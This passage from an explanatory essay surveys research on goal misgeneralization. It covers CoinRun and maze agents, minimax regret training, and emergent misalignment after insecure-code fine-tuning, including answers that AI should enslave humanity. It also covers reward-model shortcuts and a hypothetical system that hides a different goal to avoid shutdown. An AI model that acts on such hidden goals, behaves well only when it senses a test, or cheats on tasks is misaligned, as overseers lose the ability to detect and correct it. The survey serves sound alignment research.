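An agent's learned goal can also diverge from the intended one when the agent runs for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields destroyed the monsters but earned no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained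 on 200.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence about how common it is.

### How rare the deciding cases can be

The threshold was 2% in CoinRun, but it differs across environments and unintended goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents as mice in small mazes and varied the share of levels where the intended and unintended goals required different behavior. When the unintended goal was to go to the corner instead of the cheese, agents given standard training learned it until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The keys-and-chests game also required about 10%. When the unintended goal was to go to a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough.

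They also proved why a small share may not help. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and measure reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can be perfect on all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average, and

α ≤ ε,

then training may stop at this agent. With α = 1% and ε = 2%, an agent that always runs to the corner is good enough to pass, although it could fail every level in which the cheese is elsewhere.

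The same arithmetic shows when high in-distribution performance is informative. Suppose a perfect agent earns 1 on every level, the cheese has moved in 1% of training levels (α = 1%), and an agent's average is only 0.005 below perfect. The agent must reach the cheese in at least half of those levels, because failing more of them would lower its average by more than 0.005. But if α is 0, even a perfect training score doesn't indicate which goal the agent learned.

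Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent on the levels where it has the most regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret if it could have reached the cheese, but an impossible level produces none. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret on any level. So if training reduces its worst regret to ε, the agent is within ε of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels, however different it is from the training mixture.

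Existing methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, they all worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, instead of 10%. The most advanced method worked in every game even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished them, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level. Without that program, the method estimated the best possible reward from the best any agent had achieved so far. This estimate was poor in keys and chests, so the method did worse there than standard training. The methods also need a correct reward in the rare levels and a way to generate those levels.

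### Bad conduct that spreads

Training can leave much broader dispositions undecided in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese press notice on the study's publication in January 2026, GPT-4o then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

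*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the original work, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data framed as educational. The first result means that training on code as such was not the cause. One reading of the second is that unexplained flaws fit two dispositions, "write bad code" and "harm the user", and that an educational purpose removes the evidence for "harm the user". The researchers themselves suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, but they don't know how it spreads.

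The harmless result has another possible explanation. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that when all the training examples share a pattern, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, a model may learn to show the trained behavior only when that pattern is present. A model trained on "educational" flaws might therefore look well behaved partly because the test questions don't mention education.

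*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* treats emergent misalignment as one case of a general phenomenon, in which models trained on a very narrow set of examples apply the new behaviour, harmful or not, far outside it. This behaviour can be hard to predict from the examples, so filtering out suspicious data may not prevent it.

### Good conduct that fades

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to map how trained behavior carries over to new situations. It tested reward models, which judge which of two answers better follows an instruction, across 69 changes between training and test data. The results looked excellent at first. A LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, trained to judge answers about Python programming, was right 84% of the time on questions about US history, where guessing would score 50%.

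But the models had largely learned to prefer text that resembled ordinary internet writing, which usually also followed the instructions. They often failed when a prompt offered "$100" for a wrong answer, since a person on the internet might well give one to get the money. On 6 of the 15 hardest changes, even methods that used the models' internal representations scored near or below chance. These models are old, but if a shortcut can pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a model learned the intended behavior.

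OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether stories about AI systems affect a model's later behavior. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which AI systems made good choices, and a second copy on the same number in which they made bad choices. A third copy got neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

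On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In chat tests, the copy trained on good choices and the one trained on bad choices scored about the same, with two exceptions. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. In tests that involved taking actions, such as an impossible coding task that measures whether a model cheats, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

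Both sets of documents raised some chat scores compared with no documents. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment failures may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end. They also note that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

These results are compatible with emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained the models' own answers, whereas OpenAI's documents described other AI systems and were followed by a long stage of reasoning training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found partial generalization. After training on liberal or conservative conversations, a model's political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

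### Training that fits two behaviours

Other experiments on language models are closer to the coin problem. The researchers started with models that already followed an instruction, then trained them only on prompts where following it and ignoring it gave the same answer. In one case, a tag in the prompt named the language to reply in.

| Tags in training | Tag in the test | After training, the model |
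|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | answered in English |
| Spanish | English | still followed the tag |
| English, French, German | Spanish | still followed the tag |
| English, British English, Scottish English | Spanish | answered in English |

The models had followed the training tags correctly from the start, so the change could not be predicted from their accuracy on those tags. The last two rows both have three different tags, but only in the first of them does the model have to pay attention to the language. This agrees with the earlier experiments on reasoning, in which three difficulty levels helped only if they were far apart.

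The first two rows are more troubling because they differ only in which language came first. The researchers think the model's much greater exposure to English may explain the difference, but they aren't satisfied with that explanation. Other small changes also mattered. Training a model to mention elephants didn't stop it from mentioning cats when told to, but training it to mention plants did stop it from mentioning animals. The researchers doubt that any short theory will predict such cases. Without one, a developer has to test the behaviour directly.

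### What accuracy trends say about goals

The linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on old and new data have become evidence in an argument about AI risk. Some people worry that training will probably produce unintended goals, because far more unintended goals than intended ones fit the data. Optimists answer that if gradient descent picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, networks would fail on ordinary test data too, and larger networks would do worse because they can represent more wrong functions. In practice, larger networks usually do better, and judging by Miller and colleagues' results, higher accuracy usually carries over to new data. The optimists conclude that networks almost always learn genuine patterns.

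That is a good argument against random choice, but it is much weaker as an argument that networks learn the *intended* goal, because "the reward is at the right-hand end" was a real pattern in CoinRun. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right would have earned the same reward in training. On a plot of new performance against old, the two would match on old performance and differ on new, so we could not use a trend line to determine which one training had produced.

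Critics add that the next change may be unlike the changes the trends are based on. They compare this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors reliably for years until too many want their money back.

When the training data never separates two goals, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Koch and colleagues expect this bias to favour a goal that is simpler than the intended one, earns reward more often or is easier to predict. But it may also favour the intended goal, and for many everyday tasks it evidently does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training an agent in an environment that fits several goals may lead to goal misgeneralization, but does not establish how likely that is. So the critics are right about what the trends can't show, but it doesn't follow that a network will probably learn the wrong goal.

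Shah and colleagues describe the most worrying case, in which two advanced systems behave identically during training, even if the reward is perfectly specified. One does what its designers want, while the other has a different goal but knows that people will shut it down if it behaves badly. The difference would appear only once the second system could act without being stopped, and a developer can't easily include that situation in training.

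### Broader training or more caution

One response is to add training situations in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues confirmed that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun, but they doubt that developers can anticipate every variation that matters. They imagine an assistant that learned to book Alice's dinners before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might have learned to "book restaurants" instead of to "arrange what Alice prefers", because nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

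Some people propose generating many scenarios in which a language model faces a high-stakes decision, such as whether to evade human control, and training it to make the right choice. If the scenarios look artificial, the model may learn to behave well only when it recognizes a test. OpenAI raises a similar concern that training on alignment documents could reduce bad behaviour in tests by making models better at noticing that they are being evaluated.

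The other response is to accept that some goals will remain ambiguous and train systems to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues let their company's algorithm explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins and no reward. It produced two possible goals, which corresponded to the coin and the end of the level. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This rose to 71.70% when a person looked at two pictures and picked the right goal. The algorithm needed access to the new levels, so the experiment did not test behaviour in a situation it had no data on.

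A system could also ask for help, but it has to know when. In experiments on CoinRun and the maze, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking too long. That makes sense, because a level with a moved coin looks almost exactly like a familiar one. In tests of language-model agents, researchers added a line to the prompt telling the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

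A system that considers every goal consistent with its training, and acts only when all of those goals favor the same action, may hardly ever act. These methods also depend on the system's cooperation. The rostering network might request help if it were uncertain whether a night shift was legal, but a network trained only to avoid reversals would have no reason to, because nobody reverses anything at night.
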